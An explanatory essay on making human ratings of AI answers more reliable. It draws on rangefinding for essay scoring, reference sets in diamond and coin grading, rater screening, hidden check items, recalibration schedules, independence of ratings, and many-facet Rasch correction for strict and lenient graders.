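Essay scorers use anchor papers, which are real student essays that show what each score on the rubric means. Testing organizations usually choose them in a process called rangefinding. Staff collect a broad sample of essays, often from a trial of the question. Experienced teachers and scorers on a panel each score the essays alone, then discuss where they disagree. The panel keeps several papers for each score point, often including a weak, a typical and a strong example, and writes a note explaining each score. If members still disagree about an essay, the panel may set it aside or use it in training as a difficult case.

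A panel can choose reference diamonds that differ only in yellowness, but it can't isolate a single property of an essay in the same way. A paper given a 4 for its argument may also have neat paragraphs and a joke in the opening line, and scorers have to work out which of these features led to the 4. The choice of papers can therefore influence the standard more than the choice of diamonds can.

*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) tested how the choice of anchor papers affects scores. Raters scored the same student writing with the same rubric, using anchor papers from a single school grade in one condition and from three grades in the other. The researchers analyzed the scores with Rasch models, which estimate writing quality and rater severity separately. The two conditions produced different score levels and different rankings of the essays. The researchers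 attributed this to the anchor papers, not to a difference in severity between the groups of raters.

The difference in level is easy to explain, since a ten-year-old's essay may look excellent beside classmates' work and average beside that of older pupils. A conversion table could correct that difference, as it could for two card-grading firms with different cutoffs, but it could not correct the change in rank order. Perhaps raters who saw papers from older pupils focused more on the quality of the argument, while those who saw papers from a single grade focused more on spelling and sentence structure. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that the people who choose the examples set part of the standard, even if somebody else wrote the rubric.

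The same could happen with AI answers. A developer that takes its reference examples from an old, weak model will teach annotators to grade generously. It may also teach them to look for the old model's faults, such as broken formatting, and to overlook subtler ones, such as an unsupported claim in a polished report.

### Tests on AI images and text

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which six professional annotators checked whether AI-generated images showed the landmark, artistic style or named character that the prompt asked for. The images came from three models and 30 prompts. When the annotators had only a yes-or-no question, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When they also saw three reference images of the landmark, style or character beside each generated image, they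 answered "unsure" 2.5% of the time.

Agreement also improved, though less dramatically. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.47 without references to 0.57 with them, and to 0.64 when annotators also rated similarity on a graded scale instead of answering yes or no. The confidence intervals for the lowest and highest values overlap (0.25 to 0.68 and 0.54 to 0.72), so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also recalculated alpha for random subsets of the six annotators to test how much it depended on who took part. With references, alpha became stable at about four annotators, but without references it had not stabilized even with all six.

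These images showed annotators what the Eiffel Tower or a Van Gogh looks like but gave no examples of a 3 or a 4, so the experiment supports giving annotators knowledge they lack but offers little evidence about fixing cutoffs. For AI answers, the closest equivalent would be a verified answer or a short list of facts for a question outside the annotator's expertise. Changing the question sometimes improved agreement more than reference images did. For visual defects, Eldesokey and colleagues replaced a five-point rating with a brush for marking the faulty areas, and alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

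Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, used specimens of known grade for text. They wanted to place new summaries and chatbot replies on existing rating scales without paying for new human ratings. For each grade, they collected anchor texts on which the existing human ratings and strong AI models agreed. An AI model then compared each new text with the anchors, and every possible grade r received a score:

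(share of grade r − 1 anchors the text beats) + (share of grade r + 1 anchors it loses to) − |share of grade r anchors it beats − share it loses to|

The text gets the grade with the highest score. Suppose a summary beats every anchor graded 2, half of those graded 3, a quarter of those graded 4 and none graded 5. Grade 3 scores 1 + 0.75 − 0 = 1.75 and grade 4 scores 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the summary gets a 3. Using several anchors for each grade prevents one badly chosen anchor from determining the result. Diamond graders use the same method by hand, except that their anchors mark the boundaries between grades rather than represent whole grades.

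The same paper gives a reason to choose anchors that raters independently gave the same grade, rather than texts whose ratings only average to that grade. Three annotators had rated each summary from 1 to 5. Researchers often average such ratings, which makes a summary rated 2, 3 and 4 look the same as one rated 3 by everyone. When Hu and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries again, the new judgments matched the old order in 88% of pairs whose averages were neighboring whole grades, such as 1 and 2, but in only 42% of pairs in which one average fell between grades, such as 1 and 1⅓. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the second kind of pair is much closer in quality.

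The style of the examples can matter as well. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) describes a program that converts free-text survey answers into points on a scale by measuring how closely each answer resembles a set of anchor statements. Rewording the anchors to sound more natural raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, far more than any other change. The study involved no human raters, but people who grade real answers would probably also find real answers more useful as examples than artificial ones.

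Some projects already give human raters graded examples. For *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 people rated illustrated explanations on seven qualities, each with three possible scores, after seeing one good and one bad example of each quality. Examples of the two extremes are easy to find, but raters who see only these still have to guess where "acceptable" begins and ends.

None of these studies compared people given graded reference answers with people given the same guideline without them, so we don't know how much reference answers would improve labels on chatbot answers. A developer could measure this cheaply by randomly assigning annotators to the two conditions and comparing how well those in each group agree with each other and with a separate panel of experts.

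### Building a set for AI answers

A developer should start by grouping tasks by type, because references for medical questions will mislead annotators grading short stories, just as yellow reference diamonds mislead graders of brown ones. For each type, it can sample real answers from the models that annotators will be grading. The sample should include weak answers, which the developer may need to search for deliberately because a random sample may contain very few.

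Several experts should then grade the candidates independently, without seeing each other's scores or the name of the model. The number of experts depends on how precisely the developer wants to place each example. On the invented ten-grade scale from earlier, each grade was 10 points wide and a single rater's error was 5 points. To reach the diamond laboratory's tolerance of about a fifth of a grade, or 2 points, the developer would need to average the scores of about seven experts, since 5/√7 is 1.9. Paying that many experts to grade one answer is expensive, but it is worthwhile for an example that will influence thousands of labels.

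The set needs both clear and borderline examples, and the developer has to choose them differently. Experts will usually agree on an answer in the middle of a grade, so agreement is a good test for a clear example. An answer on the edge between a 3 and a 4 should split them about evenly. If the developer keeps only the answers everyone agrees on, it will discard the examples that define the cutoffs. For borderline examples, it should look for even splits, have the panel decide which grade each answer gets, and record the decision as a ruling. Some splits will come from disagreement about the criteria, such as whether a blunt tone is a fault, and the developer should settle that in the guideline first.

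Each example also needs a reason for its score. *MIRA* (2026), a system for choosing training data, gives its AI scorer reference examples with a score and a one-sentence explanation. People need the explanation just as much, because a bare 3 could refer to anything in the text. An explanation such as "This is a 3 because it omits the fee, which the user needs in order to apply" can guide decisions about other answers.

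A small set of reference examples can grow out of the disagreements that annotators run into. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes one way to do this. An AI judge had scored surgeons' comments to trainees on six qualities. The researchers chose 30 of the comments, five for each quality, spread across the high, middle and low scores. Two people with surgical knowledge rated them without seeing the AI's scores and discussed any disagreement of two points or more. When both had independently given a comment the same score and it differed from the AI's, the researchers added the comment to the rubric as a new example. This added examples where the old rubric had failed, with at most two for each point on the scale.

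Annotators don't have to reread the whole set of examples to label an answer. If a five-point scale has one borderline example for each of its four cutoffs, an annotator can start with a middle one and move up or down, placing any answer in two or three comparisons. Borderline examples could also make the two yes-or-no questions in Fang and colleagues' method easier to answer consistently, because "is it above the low bar?" would become "is it better than this answer?"

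The greatest danger is that annotators will compare answers with the reference examples by their surface features. If every reference answer graded 5 is long, confident and full of headings, annotators may learn to reward those features. They would then agree with each other more, but their labels would be less valid. The diamond laboratory avoids this by using reference stones that differ only in color. A developer can sometimes do the same by editing one answer into several versions that differ only in accuracy. When this isn't possible, it can include a short, plain answer graded 5 and a long, elegant answer graded 2 because of a serious mistake, so that annotators can't rely on appearance to choose a grade.

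*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) uses examples like these to help annotators judge creative writing. Its borderline cases include responses that are useful but clichéd, vivid but off the task, and unusual but too vague, which helps annotators judge each quality separately. A developer can check for surface matching by comparing how strongly grades correlate with length among annotators who have and haven't seen the examples. If the correlation is stronger among those who have, and the experts' own grades don't justify it, the examples are causing the surface matching.

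### Renewing the set as models improve

Text doesn't yellow with age, so a developer can keep its original examples unchanged. If an example's content goes out of date, the developer should retire it or mark it with the date on which it was correct. The developer should also replace examples that annotators have seen so often that they recall the grade without reading the text, and examples that have leaked into a model's training data.

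A harder problem arises as the models improve. An answer that was among the best two years ago may now be ordinary, and if it remains the reference example for a 5, nearly every new answer will get a 5. The labels will be correct but almost useless for choosing between answers. If the developer replaces the example with a better answer, the scale will separate good answers again, but a new 4 may mean the same as an old 5. In that case, anyone who combines the two sets of labels will wrongly conclude that the models have got worse.

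It is usually better to leave the old examples in place and add a grade above them. The old labels then keep their meaning, and annotators gain room to distinguish the best answers. If the developer has to move the cutoffs, it should record which version of the set each annotator used. It should also have annotators grade one batch of answers with both versions, assigned at random, to calculate how the old grades correspond to the new ones. The essay study is a reason to compare the rankings from that batch as well as the averages. If the rankings differ by more than ordinary rater error would explain, the new examples have changed what annotators are looking for, and the developer should not pool the labels.

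New examples should go through the same independent grading as the first set, with the original examples mixed in. As with cotton, the developer should check each new version of the set against the originals, because a series of small replacements that each look reasonable can add up to a different standard.

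## Training graders and checking their work

Good anchor papers are of little use to raters who haven't learned to apply them, so an employer has to check who has learned and whether they still apply the standard properly weeks later. Companies that score school tests do this for hundreds or even thousands of raters at a time, many of whom have never met, so their routines suit AI labeling better than the routines of a small team of coin graders.

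### From hiring to dismissal

In spring 2017, about 1.7 million American students took an English test that included short written answers. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, describes how 1,329 people came to score those answers.

Applicants needed a four-year degree, references and a successful interview. New raters first studied the rubric, then a set of anchor responses for each score. They scored practice answers and got feedback on their mistakes. To qualify, they had to match the experts' scores on at least 70% of the answers in one of two ten-answer sets. Anyone who missed a score by two points, for example by giving a 0 to an answer worth a 2, failed that set outright.

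Qualified raters then scored answers online in batches of five to ten, and could send a puzzling one to their team leader with a note. Experts had scored 5% of the items in advance as a check, and raters couldn't tell these from ordinary answers. Supervisors also monitored agreement, using the 15% of answers that each went to two raters for independent scoring. If a rater did poorly on either check, a supervisor reread some of that person's work and gave feedback.

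A rater who still falls short has to retrain or leave. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the testing organization ETS, recommends setting the thresholds for both in advance. Retraining should address the rater's particular weakness, and a suspended rater should have to do better on another evaluation before returning. The employer may also need to check a sample of the scores the rater has already given, or replace those scores. AI developers should take this last step seriously, because a reward model will still learn from a careless annotator's labels if the developer dismisses the annotator but keeps the labels.

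The 2017 raters were fairly accurate. On check items, their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between teams for less than 1%. Differences between the answers being scored accounted for 22%, because some answers were hard for nearly everyone. Most of the rest was unexplained. Once a program has trained and screened its raters, it may gain more from giving the hard answers extra attention than from looking for bad raters.

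Experience, level of education and a current teaching job did not predict raters' accuracy. Raters working from home did as well as those in scoring centers, and the evening shift was only slightly worse than the day shift. Performance on the qualifying sets weakly predicted accuracy. Raters who made a two-point error on one qualifying set but passed another were later off by an extra 0.02 points on average. The test could still be useful, because the comparison leaves out people who failed it and so never scored any answers. For work like this, a trial seems a better basis for hiring than a résumé, though judging medical or legal answers probably requires more expertise than judging a schoolchild's paragraph.

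### Short tests and unlucky days

Ten answers are too few to judge a rater well. An applicant whose true accuracy is 60%, below the 70% standard, has a 38% chance of passing one ten-answer set and a 62% chance of passing at least one of two. On a single set of 50 answers with the same pass mark, that applicant's chance drops to about 10%, while an applicant whose true accuracy is 80% still has a 97% chance of passing. These figures ignore the rule about two-point errors.

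*Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) gives an example of a 50-response test for raters. To pass, raters using a six-point scale must give the correct score to at least 25 responses and be off by more than one point on at most two. The 50% pass mark is stricter than it looks, because someone guessing at random would get only a sixth of the scores right, compared with a third on a three-point scale.

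Hidden check items have the same weakness over short periods. If an annotator labels 200 answers a day and 5% are check items, each day's accuracy is measured on only ten labels. An annotator whose true accuracy is 80% will get six or fewer right on about 12% of days, and has a 92% chance of at least one such day in 20 working days. A supervisor therefore has reason to review the work after a bad day, but dismissal should wait for more evidence. The 2017 raters scored an average of about 485 check items each, enough to estimate a typical rater's accuracy to within about three percentage points.

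The number of check items a project needs depends on its raters. In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' case studies, experienced raters score every day, every 20th response is a check item, and each supervisor oversees 12 raters. In another, raters score only once a year, so every tenth response is a check item and each supervisor oversees six raters.

The check items themselves can be flawed. In the first case study, staff review any item on which fewer than 60% of raters give the official score. Sometimes the experts made a mistake, and sometimes the response is too close to a cutoff to be a fair test. Staff may turn a borderline response into a training example with an explanation.

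Many pairs in preference labeling have no correct answer, so test items must be chosen carefully. A developer can safely test annotators on a pair in which one answer contains a planted factual error. But if it dismisses annotators for disagreeing with it about whether a joke is funny, it will gradually be left with only those who share its sense of humor.

The way an employer scores its raters can also distort their work. Baldwin and colleagues warn against rewarding people for avoiding the ends of the scale. This can easily happen if near misses count as successes. On a five-point scale, a rater who gives everything a 3 is within a point of the correct score unless that score is a 1 or a 5. Employers also should not pay for speed that leaves no time for sound judgment.

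### How often to recalibrate

Many scoring programs make qualified raters pass a short calibration test before they resume scoring. ETS's *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring* describes a certification test that raters must pass every time they score. These tests take paid time, so how often raters need them matters.

Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied whether calibration affected raters' accuracy and whether calibrating less often reduced it. Each of 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays written for one of two types of prompt on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The effect of calibrating on the first day appeared to last for at least three days of scoring. The researchers concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often was unlikely to make scores less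 accurate, though the type of prompt may affect accuracy.

The result may not apply to beginners, since everyone in the study was experienced. The mix of good and bad essays also may not have matched what raters see in ordinary work. And scoring steadily for a few days is different from returning to scoring after a few weeks away. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* that longer gaps between sessions lowered accuracy in live GRE scoring.

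Together, the two studies suggest that annotators should recalibrate based on how long they have gone without labeling. An annotator who labels every day might recalibrate twice a week, while one returning after two weeks away should recalibrate before labeling anything. A new guideline or an unfamiliar kind of task would also be a good reason to recalibrate. Nobody in these studies labeled AI answers, so a developer should try two schedules and compare accuracy on hidden check items.

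### Diamonds, coins and cotton

Before training prospective color graders, the Gemological Institute of America gives them several vision tests, including one that measures how finely they can distinguish hues. According to King and colleagues, those who pass then work alongside experienced graders for several weeks. The laboratory keeps monitoring them with control stones that they grade without knowing the expected result. Because eye fatigue causes mistakes, graders work for about an hour and then take a break of at least an hour. By comparison, Baldwin and colleagues allow essay raters to score for up to about seven hours a day, with frequent breaks.

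Depending on a diamond's size, the laboratory randomly assigns it two or three graders, who must reach a consensus. Its computer system sends large stones, and any that might earn the top grade of D, to the most experienced graders. AI developers could similarly send an answer about drug doses to two doctors and a dinner recipe to one ordinary annotator.

At PCGS, the coin-grading firm, staff remove the customer's identifying information before grading begins. Each grader enters a grade without seeing anybody else's. David Hall of PCGS described the next steps in *Grading Process*, a thread on a collectors' forum. If the first two grades match, the coin gets that grade. If they don't, a third person grades it and usually agrees with one of the first two. If the three grades are consecutive, such as 63, 64 and 65, the coin gets the middle one. Graders review the few remaining cases.

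PCGS once had a "finalizer", a senior grader who made the last decision, but dropped the role because it gave one person too much power over the grade. Its rival NGC lists its president as a finalizer. A finalizer can keep a firm's standard consistent, but any quirk in that person's judgment affects every coin.

After sealing a coin in its holder, PCGS has another grader verify the grade, and changes it only if a second person agrees with the verifier that it is wrong. PCGS's *What is coin grading* adds that senior graders may compare a disputed coin with the firm's reference set. Hall said verification changed between 2% and 4% of grades. That range probably understates how often a grader who hadn't seen the first grade would disagree with it, because the verifier can see the grade on the label and may hesitate to challenge a colleague over a close call.

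Cotton classers must pass a practical examination before the US Department of Agriculture lets them class cotton. eCFR's *Requirements Under the United States Cotton Standards Act* also requires offices to hide the owner's name from classers until they have finished. An owner who disagrees with the result can pay for a review within 30 days, and the new classification replaces the old one. Apart from such a review, the owner can't resubmit the same cotton in the same way within 30 days, which makes it harder to keep trying for a better grade.

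Owners have no reason to challenge a class that is too generous, so the reviews they request will mostly catch errors that hurt them. An AI developer that relied on annotators to appeal when a supervisor rejects their labels would have the same problem, because nobody would appeal a bad label that the supervisor had accepted. To find errors in both directions, the developer has to recheck a random sample of labels.

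### Why raters should not see each other's grades

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of several raters' average score, assumes that their errors are unrelated. Raters who see each other's scores break this assumption.

Suppose two raters' independent scores correlate at 0.4, so their average has a reliability of 0.57. If the second rater sees the first one's score and moves halfway toward it, the correlation between the recorded scores rises to 0.84. A manager who puts this number into the Spearman-Brown formula will calculate a reliability of 0.91, but the actual reliability of the average has fallen to 0.52, because the first rater's error now counts three times as much as the second's.

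A supervisor's score isn't an independent check if the supervisor sees the rater's score before rereading the answer. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend considering this before using a supervisor's score in any statistic that assumes independence. Raters can discuss their reasons once everyone has recorded a score.

A test taker's identity and the order of the answers can also influence a rater. Baldwin and colleagues recommend hiding test takers' names, schools and home regions, and shuffling the answers, since an average essay looks worse after several excellent ones. AI developers should likewise hide which model wrote each answer and shuffle the answers so that no annotator sees fifty in a row from the weakest model.

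### More raters, better training or more items

If two raters' scores have a correlation (r) of 0.4, three raters give a reliability of 0.67 and five give 0.77. The table compares these raters with others whose scores correlate at 0.5, perhaps because they were better trained.

| Raters per item | Reliability if r = 0.4 | Reliability if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
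| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Three raters with an r of 0.5 are nearly as reliable as five with an r of 0.4. If a developer wants quality labels for 10,000 answers at $3 per label, going from three raters per answer to five costs another $60,000. Training that raises r from 0.4 to 0.5 is worthwhile if it costs much less than that, especially if the same people will work on the next project. For 500 answers, the extra raters cost only $3,000, so designing a course may not be worthwhile.

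A clearer rubric may be cheaper than either. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that gave a 3 to answers with a "thorough and accurate explanation" and at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version asked only for the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30%, reportedly without making the scores less valid. A developer should still check validity for itself, since raters may agree more simply because they no longer judge whether an explanation is thorough.

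Sometimes a labeling budget is better spent on more items than on more labels per item. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a model's average quality score and can afford 3,000 labels. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point and r is 0.4, one label on each of 3,000 answers gives a standard error of 0.018. Three labels on each of 1,000 answers give a standard error of 0.024, which is a third larger because the sample contains fewer answers. This assumes that the developer spreads the work over many raters, so that one severe rater can't pull the average down much.

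The earlier advice to put one label on each of many pairs in a training set follows similar reasoning. Several labels per item make sense when the individual result matters, as it does for a check item or a student's exam grade. Even in exams, more raters can't replace an adequate range of tasks, according to Baldwin and colleagues. Agreement among raters about one essay doesn't show how well the student would write another.

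### When raters disagree

Once independent raters have given different scores, the developer has to decide what to record. The choice affects the error in the final label. In the earlier example of a 100-point quality scale, each rater's error had a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the common rules give these results:

| How the developer sets the score | Standard deviation of the final error |
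|---|---|
| One rater's score | 5.0 points |
| Average of two | 3.5 points |
| Average of three | 2.9 points |
| Middle score of three | 3.3 points |
| Average of the two closest scores out of three | 4.0 points |

Dropping whichever of three scores is furthest from the other two does worse here than asking only two people and averaging their scores. Two raters often give similar scores by chance, and the discarded score contains as much information as either of the others. McCaffrey and colleagues likewise caution that excluding a discrepant score is sometimes unwise. In one of their case studies, averaging all three scores gave the most accurate and reliable result.

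One large mistake can distort an average. If one of three raters opens the wrong answer and gives a score 60 points too low, the average drops by 20 points, but the middle score hardly moves. PCGS's rule usually produces the middle of three grades. It also saves money, because when the first two grades match, a third can't change the middle grade and the firm doesn't need to get one.

When graders choose between two answers, the closest thing to an average is the share of votes each answer gets, which distinguishes a 3–0 decision from a 2–1 decision.

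Many essay-scoring programs call in a third reader only when the first two disagree badly. Some replace the second human with a computer. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a design for GRE essays in which a computer's score is used to check the human one. Reserving the third reader for large disagreements directs effort toward doubtful cases, but a mistake that both raters make never reaches that reader. If two annotators believe the same false claim in an AI answer, they will agree, and their label will enter the training data without further review.

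An expert who overrules the other raters can correct a factual error, but on a matter of taste the expert only replaces their opinions with another one. Discussion has a similar limitation. If one annotator notices a wrong date that the others missed, they can look it up and agree. But when they disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, the most confident or senior person may win, and the label will be recorded as unanimous even though the raters' opinions were not. The developer can keep the original scores alongside the final one, with a note of how the raters reached it.

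Extra readings are most valuable near a cutoff that has consequences. Baldwin and colleagues recommend another look when one rater passes a response and the other fails it. ETS adds at least one independent rating when a candidate's total is close to the passing requirement. An AI developer that trains only on answers scored 4 or higher could give a second reading to answers near that cutoff and not to the obvious 1s.

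### How AI developers screen annotators

Early RLHF projects borrowed parts of this routine. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Applicants wrote sample answers, ranked other answers and flagged sensitive content, and the researchers compared the rankings and flags with their own. The contractors who produced the training data later agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To see whether the model also suited other people, the researchers hired a separate group without the screening test, and its members agreed about 77% of the time. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it gives no sign that the screening improved agreement.

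In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and did not select them by how well their labels agreed with the researchers'. By contrast, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of tests that Meta used to select annotators. One test had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and applicants passed it if they matched the Meta team's preferences on more than 26.

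Meta's test makes sense if annotators are supposed to apply the company's judgments to new cases. If they are supposed to represent the public, the test removes the people whose disagreement the developer most needs to hear. A developer that wants both could require annotators to pass a test on questions of fact and on following instructions, but not on taste.

More recent projects have put much of their effort into checking labels after annotators submit them. Agreement on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 labels, for example, rose sharply after automated checks and human reviews. If the reviewers could see the original scores, some of that rise may have come from reviewers conforming to them. To find out, a developer could have new annotators score a sample without seeing the reviewed labels.

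Hidden check items would add a direct measure of accuracy. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* treats them as the best way to evaluate raters, and they don't require a second reading of every answer. A developer could also keep each annotator's screening score and test whether it predicts accuracy on the check items. If it doesn't, the screening test needs changing.

### Does training make raters more accurate or only more alike?

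A training course can raise agreement by teaching everyone the same mistake, and it can make individual ratings less accurate. Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, had students rate fictional instructors from written descriptions. Some students first took a course that warned them about leniency and halo effects. Their ratings showed less of both, but were less accurate than those of untrained students.

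The course had taught the students what good ratings were supposed to look like. A student who has learned to distrust high marks will lower them even for an excellent instructor, and one who has learned that equal marks are a sign of the halo effect will vary them even for an instructor who is equally good at everything. An AI developer would risk the same result by telling annotators to use the whole scale or to give no more than 10% of answers a 5.

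Training works better when it teaches people to recognize each level of quality. In frame-of-reference training, raters learn what each grade means, practice on examples, and find out how and why their scores differ from the experts'. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) reviewed the research on several kinds of training for people who rate employees' performance and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most. The 2017 scoring program trained its raters in much the same way.

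In most of these studies, however, "accurate" means close to the experts' scores. If the experts overvalue polished prose, successful training will pass on that preference. To measure accuracy without relying on anyone's taste, a developer can plant known errors in some answers, such as a wrong drug dose or a line of code that fails, and randomly assign annotators to train before or after judging them. Training has improved accuracy if it helps annotators find more of the errors without raising more false alarms.

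### Annotators who use AI tools

Some annotators use chatbots to do their work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowd workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them had used a language model. A follow-up study estimated the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it inconvenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share roughly in half.

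Both studies involved writing, which gives a researcher text to examine, but a click on "answer A is better" leaves far less evidence. The usual quality checks may even favor annotators who cheat by consulting a model, because a good model will get most of the clear-cut check items right and two annotators who consult similar models will tend to agree.

The labels may still be good, since a current model may be more accurate than a tired annotator on a technical question. But a developer that wants a model's opinion can get it directly for much less money. A developer that uses human labels to test an AI judge needs those labels to be independent of AI judges, because otherwise the test may only measure how well one model agrees with another.

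To detect annotators who copy answers from AI models, the developer could collect pairs on which careful experts agree but popular models choose the other answer, and mix them into the ordinary work. An annotator who does well on the usual check items but repeatedly makes the models' mistakes on these pairs may be copying. People can also make these mistakes on their own, so the developer should first measure how often supervised annotators make them without AI tools.

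## Correcting scores for strict and lenient graders

Even good training leaves some raters stricter than others. In October 2001, 18 trained specialists used a four-level scale to score essays by 307 people taking TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) analyzes their scores. For the same typical essay, the most lenient rater would have given 1.23 levels more than the most severe. The chapter quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who advised in 1996 using training to make each rater consistent and statistics to compensate for the remaining differences in severity.

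A rater with a low average score may have received weak work, so comparing averages is not enough to identify strict raters. In the German test, Rater 10 averaged 3.48 and Rater 15 averaged 3.58, but Rater 10 had read weaker essays. For the same typical essay, Rater 10 would have given 3.94 and Rater 15 only 3.32, which makes Rater 15 the stricter of the two.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Testing organizations often separate severity from quality with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. It extends a 1960 model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the answers, the criteria or the raters. The model gives the odds that a rater will choose a grade k over the grade just below it:

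ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τk

- θ is the latent quality of the answer.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If annotators give high marks for accuracy less readily than for grammar, accuracy has the higher δ.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τk is the cutoff for the step from grade k − 1 to grade k.

All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If one annotator is a logit more severe than another, their odds of choosing a 4 over a 3 are about 2.7 times lower for any given answer. The cutoffs between scores can be unevenly spaced. Anyone who averages raw scores has to assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that this is rarely true of rubric scores.

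Software estimates all the terms together by finding the values that make the recorded scores most probable. Developers fit reward models on the same principle.

The correction can reverse the order of two scores. In an invented example, a strict annotator gives answer A a 3 out of 5, and a lenient annotator gives answer B a 4. The developer knows from other answers both have scored that their severities are 1.5 and −1.5. The cutoffs for grades 2 to 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the criterion's difficulty is zero.

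The best estimate of an answer's quality is the value at which its rater would give the observed score on average. The cutoffs are symmetrical around zero, so a rater's average score is 3 when quality minus severity is zero. For the strict annotator, this puts A's quality at 1.5. A rater's average score is 4 when quality minus severity is about 2.05, so B's quality is about 2.05 − 1.5 = 0.55. Answer A is therefore better, despite its lower score. A rater of average severity would give A about 3.7 and B about 3.3.

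This conclusion is weak because each answer has only one score. The two quality estimates differ by only 0.95 logits, and each has a standard error of about 1.4. The correction removed a known bias but left the random error unchanged. Four scores per answer from raters of known severity would cut each standard error to about 0.7.

### What the correction changed in a real examination

Two raters scored each German essay on three criteria, which gave six scores per person. Several pairs of examinees changed places after the correction:

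| Examinee | Severity of the two raters | Raw average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 032 | 2.09 and 2.40 | 3.50 | 4.09 |
| 230 | −2.24 and −1.02 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| 111 | 2.09 and 2.40 | 4.33 | 4.84 |
| 059 | −1.00 and −2.01 | 4.50 | 4.12 |

The test rounds these averages to whole levels, so the correction would have moved Examinee 111 from level 4 to level 5 and Examinee 059 from 5 to 4. Examinee 111 had the two most severe raters in the group. Examinee 213 had one very severe rater and one very lenient one, whose biases canceled, so the correction only changed the average from 3.83 to 3.88. A developer that doesn't want to fit a model can get some of the benefit by pairing strict raters with lenient ones.

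Agreement statistics would have misled the test's managers about some raters. Raters 13 and 16, the two most severe, gave the same level to 60% of the essays they shared, and their weighted kappa of 0.67 matched the best of the 14 pairs. They agreed because they were harsh in the same way. Rater 13 agreed with the lenient Rater 03 on only 24% of essays, but Rater 03 never gave an essay a lower level than Rater 13 did, and the two put the essays in a fairly similar order. Like the card firms PSA and BGS, they disagreed mainly because their cutoffs differed.

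The correction works only for raters whose severity is consistent. The usual check, called infit, divides the squared gaps between a rater's scores and the model's predictions by the squared gaps expected from random error. A value of 1 means the gaps are as large as expected, and a common rule is that raters above 1.5 are too erratic. All 18 raters had values between 0.75 and 1.39. A value far below 1 means the scores are suspiciously predictable, perhaps because the rater copies a colleague or gives nearly everything the same grade.

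### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

A correction for severity can't fix centrality, also called central tendency, which is a rater's habit of giving mostly middle grades. A rater with this habit might have cutoffs of −6, −2, 2 and 6 instead of the −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the example. An ordinary rater would most likely give a 4 to an answer with a quality of 1.5 and a 2 to an answer with a quality of −1.5, while this rater would most likely give both a 3. This rater is too strict with good answers and too lenient with bad ones, so their average severity is zero and the correction leaves their grades unchanged.

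Central tendency harms AI training much as random flips in preference labels do, because it shrinks the recorded gap between a serious failure and a good answer. The statistical model can account for this by estimating separate cutoffs for each rater, with widely spaced cutoffs indicating central tendency. However, on a seven-point scale, 15 raters then need 90 cutoffs instead of six. Some of those estimates will rest on very few scores, since raters who favor the middle of the scale rarely give a 1 or a 7.

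A rater who gives mostly middle grades may have received mostly mediocre answers. To find out, the developer can include some excellent and some terrible answers among the hidden check items.

### Why raters need answers in common

Suppose one company's annotators score the answers of model X and average 3.2, while another company's annotators score model Y and average 3.8. No answer goes to both groups. Model Y may be better, or its annotators may be more lenient. More scores of the same kind will never settle the question, because for any number c,

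(θ + c) − (ρ + c) = θ − ρ

If the developer raises the estimated quality of every X answer and the estimated severity of every X annotator by the same amount, the model's predictions don't change. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, the manual for a widely used Rasch program, warns that the software will then report one of infinitely many equally good solutions. The estimates can still be compared within each group, but not between groups.

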